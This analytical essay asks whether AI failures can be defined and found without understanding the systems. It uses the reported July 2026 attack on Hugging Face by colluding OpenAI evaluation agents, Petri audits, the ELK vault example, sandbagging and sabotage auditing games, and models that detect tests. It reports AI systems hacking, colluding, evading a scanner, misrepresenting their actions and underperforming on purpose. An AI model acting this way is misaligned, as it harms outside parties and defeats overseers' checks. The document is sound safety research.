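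AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The agents were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated independently and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

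Existing concepts were enough to recognise this attack as a failure. Breaking into another company's systems without permission is a crime in most countries, and OpenAI treated it as a serious incident once it knew. But the scorer in a test of hacking ability only decides whether an agent has solved its task, so detecting an attack on an outside company requires a separate check on what the agents do along the way. Whatever checks OpenAI had in place, it didn't discover that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended, when the victim had already gone public. A suitable definition of failure seems to have existed, but nobody applied it in time. The dates don't show whether anyone had raised a concern earlier and been overruled, as happened with GPT-4o.

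The incident also differs from the GPT-4o case in when the harm occurred. OpenAI tested GPT-4o, released it, and then found the problem in use. At Hugging Face, the test caused the damage. A perfect judge that read each run after it finished would have reported the attack correctly, but too late to protect the company. For agents that can affect the outside world, either the judge has to apply the failure definition during the run and be able to stop it, or the test has to be isolated well enough to contain any failure.

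A person checking the 70,000 messages and files at one per minute would need about 29 forty-hour weeks. A judge model could read them much faster, but it might still miss the coordination if it assessed each agent separately, because one agent's request for another's help can look harmless until someone reads what several hundred others are doing.

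## Can failure be defined without understanding how the system works?

Many definitions of failure don't depend on how the system works. A reader judging the messages between the Hugging Face agents would need to know that breaking into a company's servers is wrong, but not how the agents' networks had produced the plan. The shop in the refund example can likewise count an unauthorised promise as a failure whether a neural network or a human clerk made it. People who no longer understand how an AI system works may therefore still be able to tell when it has gone wrong.

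Testers have at least six ways to define failure without referring to its mechanism.

| What counts as a failure | Example from the shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A bad outcome | Money leaves the account without staff approval | Harm that nobody records, or that comes later |
| Disagreement between systems | Two suppliers' chatbots answer the same customer differently | Mistakes that both make |
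| A change where nothing should change | The decision differs when the same complaint arrives in Portuguese | Mistakes made in both languages |
| A change from an earlier version | This month's chatbot promises more refunds than last month's | Faults that both versions have |
| Surprise | A reply is unlike anything in the logs | Harm that looks ordinary |
| Recognition | A manager reads a conversation and objects | Harm that doesn't show in the conversation |

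### Comparing systems, inputs and versions

*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same input and treats any difference in their outputs as a sign that at least one of them is wrong. In *Retromorphic Testing*, Yu, Mang and colleagues (2023) apply it to a Fourier transform, a calculation that breaks a signal into its frequencies. One mistyped coefficient makes their program turn the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 into 2, 1, 0, 0 (rounded down to whole numbers), when the right answer is 2, 0, 2, 0. Comparing this output with a correct program's exposes the fault, and the tester doesn't need to know where it is.

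Comparing one program with another misses the mistakes they both make. Programs by separate teams may share only a small fraction of their mistakes, but language models could share a large fraction if they learned from much the same text or if the same AI system designed them. The looping attack on KataGo also worked on Leela Zero, so comparing the two programs' estimates might not have revealed the failure.

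*Metamorphic testing* uses one program and changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, Eisele and Felderer, 2022) gives the example of an online shop. A tester can't easily check that a product search has returned everything it should, but restricting the search to one region should never add products to the list.

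Such a check may not involve the part of the program that is wrong. In a Fourier transform of N numbers, output k is

X_k = x₀ + x₁e^(−2πik/N) + x₂e^(−4πik/N) + ...

where i is the square root of −1. Adding 1 to x₀ should therefore add 1 to every output. The faulty program passes this test, because its outputs change from 2, 1, 0, 0 to 3, 2, 1, 1. The mistyped coefficient affects only the exponents, and x₀ is the one input that has no exponent to get wrong. A different check does catch the fault. When Yu and colleagues run the output back through the inverse transform, they get 0.75, 0.68, 0.5, 0.32 instead of the original sequence.

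Anyone can apply these checks without understanding the program, but understanding it helps them choose which to use. Adigun and colleagues cite earlier research that found good checks require knowledge of both the problem and the program's structure. This partly supports the argument from lost understanding, although testers who can't tell which check is best can still try many.

People also have to decide what to do when a check fails. Adigun and colleagues flew two simulated drones along separate 100-metre paths and back again, and required each drone's two flight times to agree within three seconds. On one occasion, a drone's times differed by about seven seconds because it was slow to register that it had arrived. The researchers attributed this to overload, raised the tolerance to ten seconds, and saw no more violations. They may well have been right, but the new tolerance would also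 hide a seven-second delay caused by a real fault.

For some tasks, it's hard to find anything in the output that should stay the same when the input changes. A program that recognises cats should give the same answer if the photograph becomes a little brighter, but there is no such rule for writing a poem. Aleti (2023), in *Software Testing of Generative AI Systems*, warns that suitable relations may not exist for every situation, and that people often disagree about the quality of what these systems produce. Differential testing has a similar problem, since two chatbots can give different answers that are equally good.

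Comparing a new model with its predecessor is differential testing with the old version as the second system. Developers can do this without agreeing on how much misbehaviour is acceptable, but they may miss a gradual decline. If an alarm goes off only when the failure rate rises by at least 50 per cent between releases, ten successive releases that each raise it by 40 per cent will set off no alarms, although the final rate will be about 29 times the original. Also comparing each release with a fixed early version would catch this.

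A definition based on surprise flags any run that is sufficiently unlike earlier ones. Most of these will be harmless, such as a rhyming reply to a complaint. But if one run in 1,000 is unusual and one in 1,000 of those is harmful, a reader who checks only the unusual runs will find one harmful run per thousand read, instead of one per million. The method works less well for a harm that occurs every day, because new cases will resemble earlier runs.

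### What drug trials can and can't detect

Drug trials offer a useful comparison because doctors have long used drugs without fully understanding how they work. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave 755 such patients one of these drugs, encainide or flecainide, and gave 743 others a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on the placebo. The researchers could count deaths from every cause without a theory of how the heart works, and the count showed that the theory behind the treatment was dangerously incomplete.

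Trial staff also record *adverse events*, meaning any unwelcome medical event in a participant, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. They can therefore record a symptom that nobody predicted. If the symptom is more common among people who took the drug, the researchers have reason to suspect the drug, even if they can't explain how the drug might cause it.

But a trial covers only some people for a limited time. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, doctors in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, who developed it in their teens or early twenties. A trial that followed the mothers until they gave birth could not have found this, even if staff had carefully recorded every symptom. The Boston doctors noticed a few cases because the cancer was almost unknown at that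 age. Seven of the first eight patients they studied had mothers who had taken the drug.

A trial also misses effects that nobody records. Patients on some antidepressants, for example, report sexual side effects far more often when doctors ask about them directly.

A doctor may notice a rare and strange illness from a handful of cases, but a small increase in a common illness is likely to show up only in a large comparison. If a drug raises the share of people who have a heart attack from 1 to 1.5 per cent, no single heart attack looks suspicious, and a trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

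AI developers have some advantages over drug researchers. They can run a million test conversations more easily than a hospital can recruit a thousand patients, and they can send the same message to both the old model and the new one. However, a simulated customer has no real finances or health to check a year later, so these tests record what the chatbot wrote but not how it would affect a real person's life.

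### Specification and recognition

A tester *specifies* a failure by writing a rule, before the search begins, for which runs count as failures. A person can also *recognise* a failure by looking at a run and objecting to it, possibly for a reason nobody had thought of. Adverse-event reports rely partly on recognition, as did the OpenAI testers who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off but couldn't name the problem.

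If people can recognise a failure when they see it, developers don't need to list every kind in advance. But someone has to see the run, and a person reading runs at random will probably miss a rare failure. Developers therefore often have a judge model read every run first and flag anything that looks concerning, and people then read the flagged runs. Finding an unanticipated kind of failure then depends on whether the judge can recognise one that its instructions don't describe.

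### Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a tool for auditing language models in this way. One model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates any tools the model under test tries to use. It follows *seed instructions*, short scenario descriptions written by researchers. In one, the auditor plays a hospital patient who believes a doctor is poisoning them. In another, it may communicate only with up and down arrows. A judge model then scores the transcript.

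The first release had 111 seeds and 36 scoring dimensions. Some dimensions were specific, such as deceiving the user, but "misaligned behavior" was a deliberate catch-all for anything that might be concerning. Anthropic tested 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each model tested.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seeds, adding scenarios such as collusion between agents. Version 3 appeared in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions, with conversations of up to 30 turns by default. Testers can replace any of these with their own. Anthropic also describes an add-on, Dish, that makes tests more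 realistic by using a model's real system prompt and usual surrounding software.

In several scenarios in the first release, models with powerful tools and permission to act independently tried to blow the whistle on apparent wrongdoing by their fictional employers. After reading transcripts from one model, the researchers listed four factors that might explain this and designed tests for each. In one test, a company was dumping clean water into the ocean. The documents described this as safe, but some messages discussed keeping it quiet. Some models still tried to report the company, which suggests that they were partly responding to how suspicious the story sounded. In the second release, Grok 4 often acted without being asked and then misrepresented what it had done.

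None of these findings is clearly a failure that nobody had described before. Anthropic had already seen whistleblowing in earlier tests, and Grok 4 combined two behaviours that Petri scored separately. The reports about clean water were more surprising, but researchers had written that scenario to test an idea they got from reading other transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that people have to supply the hypotheses, because the models it used were poor at inventing realistic scenarios and better at producing variations on them. That was in October 2025, and newer models may be better at inventing scenarios.

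Petri's rubric includes a catch-all for anything concerning, so in principle any failure it finds falls within the rubric. In practice, the catch-all covers only what the judge finds concerning, and judges differ. As a judge, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did. Anthropic considers some inconsistency in a judge's scores useful in exploratory work, because an inconsistent judge is less likely to underrate a whole group of important transcripts every time.

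Greater realism can also make a failure harder to produce. Together, the second release's two realism measures reduced how often Claude models mentioned that they might be in a test, by a median of 47 per cent. But the researchers achieved this partly by burying the opportunities for misbehaviour in ordinary material, and some models then overlooked those opportunities.

### Replaying real conversations

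OpenAI uses its customers' conversations instead of seeds, a method it described in December 2025. Developers cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and let the new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on four releases in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. Because the messages come from real users, they can include requests that no tester would have thought of, and they look less like a test than conventional evaluations do. A detector classified 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and at least 98.9 per cent of conversations from conventional evaluations.

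Before measuring the results, the researchers chose 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task, and gave a judge model separate instructions for each. An automated audit also searched for kinds of misbehaviour outside the list.

The best evidence that the audit can find a failure outside the rubric comes from GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI wasn't tracking this behaviour, later called *calculator hacking*, when it released the model. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have found it before release. This is a better candidate than anything in the Petri releases, but they ran the check afterwards, when they already knew about the behaviour. They call this limited evidence, from a single and fairly common case. People also easily recognised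 the behaviour as dishonest once they saw it.

The researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003 per cent of GPT-5.4's replies. They then audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds. A new kind that occurred at their exact threshold, 0.00286 per cent, would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5 per cent.

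The calculation assumes that the audit detects every new kind that appears at least ten times. This assumption matters more than the sample size. If the judge classifies some harmful behaviour as normal, that behaviour could appear in 7,000 of the conversations without the audit reporting anything new. Even if the assumption holds, a failure just below the threshold could occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies.

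Known failures were also hard to forecast. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay and the real system. A rise in the failure rate after a release also doesn't necessarily mean that the new model is worse. In the earlier releases, misbehaviour in a typical category varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, possibly because OpenAI had changed the models' instructions.

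### The vault and the camera

A failure can't be recognized from evidence that looks the same whether or not anything has gone wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents this as a central problem in making powerful AI systems safe.

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Locking the door against a thief produces good footage, but so does letting the thief take the diamond and putting a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the system may have to represent that the diamond is gone, but people see only the footage.

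No definition of failure based on this footage can distinguish the two cases. A judge must accept both or reject both, and rejecting both would raise a false alarm every night that the diamond is safe. A more intelligent judge would do no better, because it would have the same evidence. People can specify the failure exactly, since everyone agrees that the diamond should still be in the vault, but they can't recognise it from the footage. OpenAI's testers had the opposite problem with GPT-4o, because they could recognise that something was wrong but couldn't specify it.

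Asking the system about the diamond may not give a reliable answer. Developers could train it to answer such questions by rewarding answers that match what people believe, but the system could then learn either to report what its own internal information indicates or to predict what a person watching the camera would say.

| What happened | Camera shows | Honest report | Prediction of a person's answer | Answer people reward |
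|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody came in | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Thief took the diamond | Empty stand | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Thief took it and left a picture | Diamond | Stolen | Safe | Safe |

Both strategies receive full reward in the first two cases. In the third, people reward the wrong answer, so training favours the system that predicts their mistake. Leaving such cases out of training doesn't solve the problem because, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, the remaining examples don't favour telling the truth over saying what the questioner believes. Comparing two systems trained this way might not help either, since both could learn to give the answer people expect.

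Someone who could read the system's internal information about the diamond would have evidence that the footage lacks. This is a much stronger objection to defining failure without understanding how the system works than the possibility that a tester forgot to list something.

### How much the vault problem matters

The simplest reply is to add another sensor, such as a scale under the diamond, since a picture in front of the camera won't affect the weight. But if the system also uses the predicted weight to choose its actions, it may choose a plan that replaces the diamond with a stone. A sensor that isn't used to choose actions avoids this problem at first. But suppose it catches 99 of every 100 plans that involve tampering. If people reject each plan it catches and ask for another, a system that keeps proposing tampering will get one past the sensor after about a hundred attempts on average.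 People would do better to stop and investigate at the first alarm.

People can also wait for a failure to become obvious. The owner may eventually open the vault or try to sell its contents, and will then discover the theft without understanding the AI system. Waiting is reasonable if the owner can recover or tolerate the loss, but not if the hidden failure is a catastrophe.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking for anomalies inside the model instead of in its behaviour. For example, a model normally predicts that a camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there. If it later predicts the same picture for a different reason, a detector could flag the case even though the footage looks normal. People wouldn't have to understand either reason, but they would need a way to tell the two apart inside the network and a set of ordinary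 cases they could trust to be free of tampering. Even then, the detector might flag a harmless difference, such as a new display case for the diamond.

The vault is a thought experiment, so it provides no evidence of how often such failures occur. The Hugging Face agents left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. OpenAI's long-running model came closer to the vault example when it disguised a login credential to get it past a scanner, but people could still work out what it had done. These cases show that AI systems can get past a particular check, not that they can remove all the evidence a person might use. However, people would not have discovered a successful deception like the one in the vault example, so known cases would not include it.

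### Harm after the test or beyond its scale

Some harms happen only after the test ends. A chatbot might make people dependent on it over several years, which neither a 30-turn conversation nor a single replayed reply can show. One of OpenAI's 20 categories covers replies that encourage emotional dependence. Such replies are a sensible warning sign, but detecting them doesn't show whether users become dependent.

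Other failures occur only when many people use a system. A navigation app can get one driver home sooner by sending them down a quiet street to avoid traffic, but if it sends ten thousand drivers down the same street, the street becomes jammed. A judge that read each instruction separately would find it reasonable.

Small effects can also add up to a large harm, even if no individual conversation contains anything objectionable. Suppose conversations with a chatbot shift the share of people who vote for one party by a tenth of a percentage point. In an election with 100 million voters who all use the chatbot, this moves 100,000 votes. But in a close race, an experiment would need nearly four million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift.

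Developers can release a system to a few people and watch what happens before expanding access, much as drug regulators continue to collect reports after approving a drug. This works for harms that appear early and can be reversed, but it can miss harms that appear only when many people use the system. For example, a navigation app released to 1 per cent of drivers might never send enough cars down a street to block it.

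Simulation can go further. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent, so they had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When this model had access to the original run, a copy of the code and other aids, a judge choosing between a real run and a simulated one picked the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance. This tested how realistic a single agent's work looked, but a realistic simulation of a million agents would also have to reproduce how they and the people around them react to one another. That requires knowledge of roads, markets or elections more than of neural networks.

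Testers can also look for smaller events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as an agent trying to gain access it shouldn't have. This is probably the most practical option, but testers need a theory of which events matter. The heart drugs show how such a theory can go wrong. Irregular heartbeats were a warning sign, yet the drugs that suppressed them increased the number of deaths. Researchers learned this by counting deaths in a trial, but AI developers can't test their choice of warning signs by waiting to count catastrophes.

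## Which limit does the argument from lost understanding depend on?

Choosing which warning signs to watch for requires some theory of how a catastrophe might happen, so testing depends on understanding in at least one way. The argument from lost understanding makes the stronger claim that people who no longer understand AI systems will miss dangerous failures they would otherwise have found. To see how much each limit contributes to this argument, we can suppose that testers have overcome that limit and ask what remains of the argument.

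### Removing one limit at a time

A complete input language would weaken the argument from lost understanding very little. Testers could send any message and stage any situation an agent might meet, for as long as they liked and with real money at stake. The tester at the shop could then write in Portuguese, but the search might still take centuries to reach the right message, and the scan would still not flag "your money is on its way".

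If instead the search were perfect but the definition stayed the same, the search would report every run it can produce that the definition marks as a failure, however rare. The tester would learn, for example, that some odd string of 20 tokens makes the chatbot write "we will refund you". But no number of extra runs would reveal a promise worded differently or a disclosed address, and a definition based on the camera's picture would still miss the theft in the vault example.

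If the definition of failure is perfect but the search is weak, the judge recognises any harmful run, including kinds of harm nobody has described, but only after the search has produced it. This looks like the ordinary problem of finding rare events. Lost understanding makes it worse only if understanding would have led the search to the failure sooner.

For example, suppose that understanding the system makes each draw a hundred times as likely to find the failure, and that the tester can make a million independent draws.

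| Chance per draw without understanding | Chance of missing it without understanding | Chance of missing it with understanding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |
| 1 in a million | 37% | nearly 0 | 37 points |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | nearly 0 | 90 points |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 37% | 62 points |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99.99% | 99% | 1 point |

The loss matters most for moderately rare failures, because testers find common failures without understanding and miss the rarest even with it. With 100 million draws, a tester without understanding does as well as the better-informed tester did with a million. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow a hundredfold in just under four years, which could make up for a loss of this size if testing gets a proportional share of the growth. But by then AI systems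 will also handle far more conversations, so failures that were once too rare to matter may start to occur.

| Limit removed | What the search can still miss | What understanding could still help with |
|---|---|---|
| Input language | Rare failures, and results the definition doesn't count | Where to look and what to count |
| Search bias | Results the definition doesn't count, and situations nobody can stage | What to count |
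| Failure definition | Rare failures, and situations nobody can stage | Where to look |

The argument from lost understanding does not depend on any single limit, but its strength depends on which limits remain. If testers have a perfect definition of failure, losing understanding mostly causes a delay, which more computing can shorten. If they have a perfect search instead, the loss can leave a permanent gap. If only the input language limited them, knowing how the model works would help much less, because staging a situation mostly takes knowledge of the place where the agent will work.

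### Where to look and what to count

A mechanic who knows that a car's fuel line runs close to the exhaust will check that spot for leaks. Everyone already agrees that a leak is a fault, so this knowledge only helps the mechanic decide where to look. If the mechanic learns that exhaust fumes contain an odourless poison, they will start to treat a faint draught from the engine into the cabin as a fault. This second piece of knowledge, which is more about the human body than about the car, changes what the mechanic counts as a fault.

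If AI systems took over car design, people might no longer know where the fuel line runs, but they would still know about the poison. Similarly, if AI systems designed other AI systems, people would probably lose more of the knowledge that helps a search than of the knowledge that helps them define failure. The main exception is a harm whose only early evidence is inside the system, as with the stolen diamond.

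### Auditing games

Researchers have used *auditing games* to measure how much a view of a model's internals helps people find its flaws. One group plants a flaw in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can compare how well auditors do with different tools.

In a game devised by Marks and colleagues in 2025, an auditor had to find the hidden motive behind a target model's odd behaviour to win. The target aimed for high scores from its *reward model*, the program that scores replies during training, even where it could identify those scores as wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers gave a model such a motive. They trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in reward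 models, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal the reason.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. Anthropic also had AI agents play the game in 2025. A single agent found the motive in 13 per cent of attempts, and it often failed because it stopped looking for alternatives to an early idea. The rate rose to 42 per cent when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings.

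These successes depended heavily on the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, if it was trained on the same data as the target model. The agents failed if the autoencoder's training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The autoencoder may therefore have worked largely as a search engine for incriminating documents.

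Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a different tool, which turns activations into ordinary sentences. One language model describes the activations, and a second tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. Even when the prompt was harmless, such as a request for an omelette recipe, the descriptions sometimes mentioned the target's motive or named the Oxford study. Agents with this tool found the motive more often than agents without it, and could find it without seeing the training data. However, the describing model began as a copy of the target, so it had indirectly learned from the same documents. Descriptions of activations from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the motive.

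The descriptions also contain many false statements, though usually about the right subject. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false statements and improved results on several auditing tasks. They also found that training the tool for longer could make it worse at some of these tasks.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

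Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all the copies not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. A judge model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

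| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that gets the target to continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Changes to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

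None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. Tools that do use them raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, agents with these tools did nearly four points worse on average than agents that could only chat.

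An agent can still use a model's internals to decide where to look. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On an easy version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts by chatting. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because the tool showed features related to AI governance and the agent then asked about that subject. But with the helper that supplied first words, it succeeded in 15 without access to the internals.

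Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Getting the model to write the user's messages helped the agent discover this, while none of the tools that use the model's internals did. Many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated staff of different companies. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two versions, and the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with one and 14 of 16 with the other.

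In other games, access to internals gave uneven results. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that recovered planted aims, such as advertising a fictitious dessert, in all six pairs of runs. But the researchers compared prompts that brought out each aim with prompts that did not, so they had already decided where to look. In a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that they classified one model correctly, and then two when they were allowed to train the models. Detectors that read activations gave better evidence than the models' replies, but harmless quirks, such as using double negatives, set off false alarms.

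Taylor and colleagues also found that training on one correct answer restored the full performance of every underperforming model. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was a poor way to identify the dishonest ones. A developer could still use it on every model, so people can sometimes remove a fault without finding it.

### What the games leave out

The games give only limited support to the claim that understanding helps a search, because varied prompts often worked as well as looking at the model's internals, or better. But the available tools show only a small part of how a model works, so their modest results don't show that real understanding would help little. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained them in directly, and such narrow training leaves traces that are easier to read than those of a flaw that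 developed gradually.

The games provide much less evidence about what to count as a failure. Somebody has to describe a behaviour before it can be planted, so the games can measure whether auditors find a kind of failure that nobody has described to them, but not how often they find one that nobody has conceived. A model may also have real faults that its makers didn't plant, and an AuditBench agent that reported one of these instead of the planted behaviour would score nothing.

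Some evidence suggests that agents fail to recognize what they have found. One model became more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this clearly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious case. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. Using about 2,100 transcripts produced by Petri, a human auditor correctly identified all five models in under two hours.

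The automated audit alone exposed only one of the saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but its overall conclusions left out two of them. Their average scores didn't stand out either, because the harmless models misbehaved in many small ways. The search and the judgement of single runs had worked, but the step from those judgements to an overall conclusion had failed. The human auditor fixed this by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, which needed a good idea of what sabotage looks like but no knowledge of the models' internal workings.

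### The case for each limit

If the argument aims to show that testers will never find some failures, it most plausibly depends on the definition of failure, because more computing can't make up for a definition that leaves those failures out. Defining failure also involves questions that more searching can't settle. Lermen points out that there is no agreed answer to what it means for a system to be aligned, or to how it should act when the people instructing it want conflicting things.

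But these questions were open long before AI systems did any research, so a loss of understanding can't explain them. The argument is also about catastrophes, and people can define most of these, such as mass deaths or a seized power grid, by their outcome. The argument does depend on the definition of failure when a harm looks innocent until it is too late to undo, provided that people who understood the system would have recognised the danger earlier.

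If catastrophes are easy to name, the hard part may be triggering them in a test, which would mean the argument depends on search bias. Everyone would object to an agent that copied itself to a stranger's server and disabled its monitors, but the agent might do this only after a very unusual series of events. Somebody who knew how it made decisions could direct the search towards those events. The model that opposed AI regulation is a harmless example of how this might work.

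However, searches in Go and in OpenAI's work on GPT-Red found causes of failure that their designers hadn't foreseen, and the best search aids in AuditBench worked without access to the model's internals. A search couldn't find a trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048 even if the tester understood the model perfectly. Search bias therefore supports only a modest version of the argument, in which lost understanding makes some failures slower to find. This delay could still be dangerous if the developer releases the system before the search finds those failures.

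The argument may depend on the input language because a test can't fully reproduce deployment. Even a very accurate copy may not be enough, because the model might notice a remaining difference and behave well only during the test. The 2026 paper *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* concludes that when models can do this, a lack of observed failures is no longer strong evidence of safety.

There is good evidence that models notice tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their description tool to Claude Opus 4.6 during 16 evaluations. In ten of these, more than 5 per cent of transcripts showed signs that the model suspected a test, and in seven of the ten it never said so. The researchers can't check the descriptions against what the model believed, but the signs generally became less common when they made the prompts more realistic. Lermen also cites a result from Mythos Preview,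 which misbehaved modestly more when Anthropic suppressed its internal representation of being in a test. Ordinary tests had therefore made the model look slightly better behaved than it was.

How much this matters depends on how often a test deceives the model. Let t be the share of tests that the model takes for real use, and suppose that it misbehaves only when it believes that a situation is real. If its belief is independent of the other things that trigger the failure, the chance of seeing the failure in one draw falls from q to

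t × q

The search needs ten times as many runs if t is 0.1, and no number of runs is enough if t is zero. A model that recognises some tests therefore slows the search down, but if it recognises every test, the failure is outside the input language.

Developers can try to raise t. Anthropic has studied how easily its coding audits can be distinguished from real use, and whether giving the auditor real deployment resources makes this harder. Developers can also change the model's internals, as Anthropic did when it suppressed the representation of being in a test. In this case, some understanding of the model helps to overcome a limit of the input language that a more realistic environment might never overcome. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* proposes checking whether a detector can distinguish tests from deployment using the model's activations. If it can, the information is available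 to the model, though the model may not act on it.

The best reply to the case for the input language is that models built under human direction already recognise tests. This is a serious problem for testing, but it would exist even if people had designed every part of the model. It supports the argument from lost understanding only if models designed by AI are better at recognising tests, or if people are less able to detect that those models recognise them.

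The argument's strongest conclusion, that people will never find certain failures, depends on the definition of failure and on the fairly narrow class of harms that give no recognisable warning. Search bias supports a weaker conclusion, but the one with the most evidence.

### Unconceived alternatives

Nobody can give an example of a failure that nobody has conceived, so the evidence for such failures must be indirect. Kyle Stanford discusses a similar problem in the philosophy of science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists adopted, even though those theories fitted the evidence of the time as well as the accepted theory did. Today's scientists are probably failing to think of some such theories too. *Review of the book Exceeding Our Grasp* notes that Stanford takes his history from biology, whereas most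 of the earlier debate was about physics.

Stanford criticizes *eliminative inference*, which Konstantinou explains in a 2022 seminar handout as reaching a conclusion by excluding all its competitors. A detective who clears four suspects and arrests the fifth assumes that the culprit is one of the five. The physicist Pierre Duhem, whom Stanford quotes, asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" A developer who lists the ways a model could fail, tests for each, and concludes that the model is safe similarly assumes that the list is complete.

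In the inductive version of the argument, testers have always overlooked some failures, so they are probably overlooking some now. Cases such as Heartbleed and the attacks on KataGo support this very well for unforeseen causes of failure. The evidence is much weaker for unforeseen kinds of failure, of which calculator hacking is perhaps the best example. The induction also gives no reason to expect that an overlooked failure will be catastrophic.

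In *What you don't know can't hurt you*, Chakravartty (2007) accepts that scientists overlook good alternatives, but denies that this undermines all their beliefs. Some parts of a theory survive when scientists replace the rest. Physicists from Thomson to Bohr disagreed about what electrons were, yet all of them believed in negative charge. Chakravartty argues that they had good reason to believe in it, because they knew enough about its causes and effects to manipulate charged things in highly systematic ways.

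Testers could adopt a similar standard and trust a finding about a model if it lets them control the model's behaviour. Current tools don't meet this standard. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", they altered its activations to make it plan for "mouse" instead, which worked only about half the time.

Even perfect control of this sort wouldn't fully answer the worry about safety. Chakravartty's reply protects claims about what is there. For example, we can still believe that electrons have negative charge after discovering that they have other properties. But a claim that a model is safe is mainly a claim that it has no way of causing a disaster, so we can't keep believing it after discovering another way the model can cause one.

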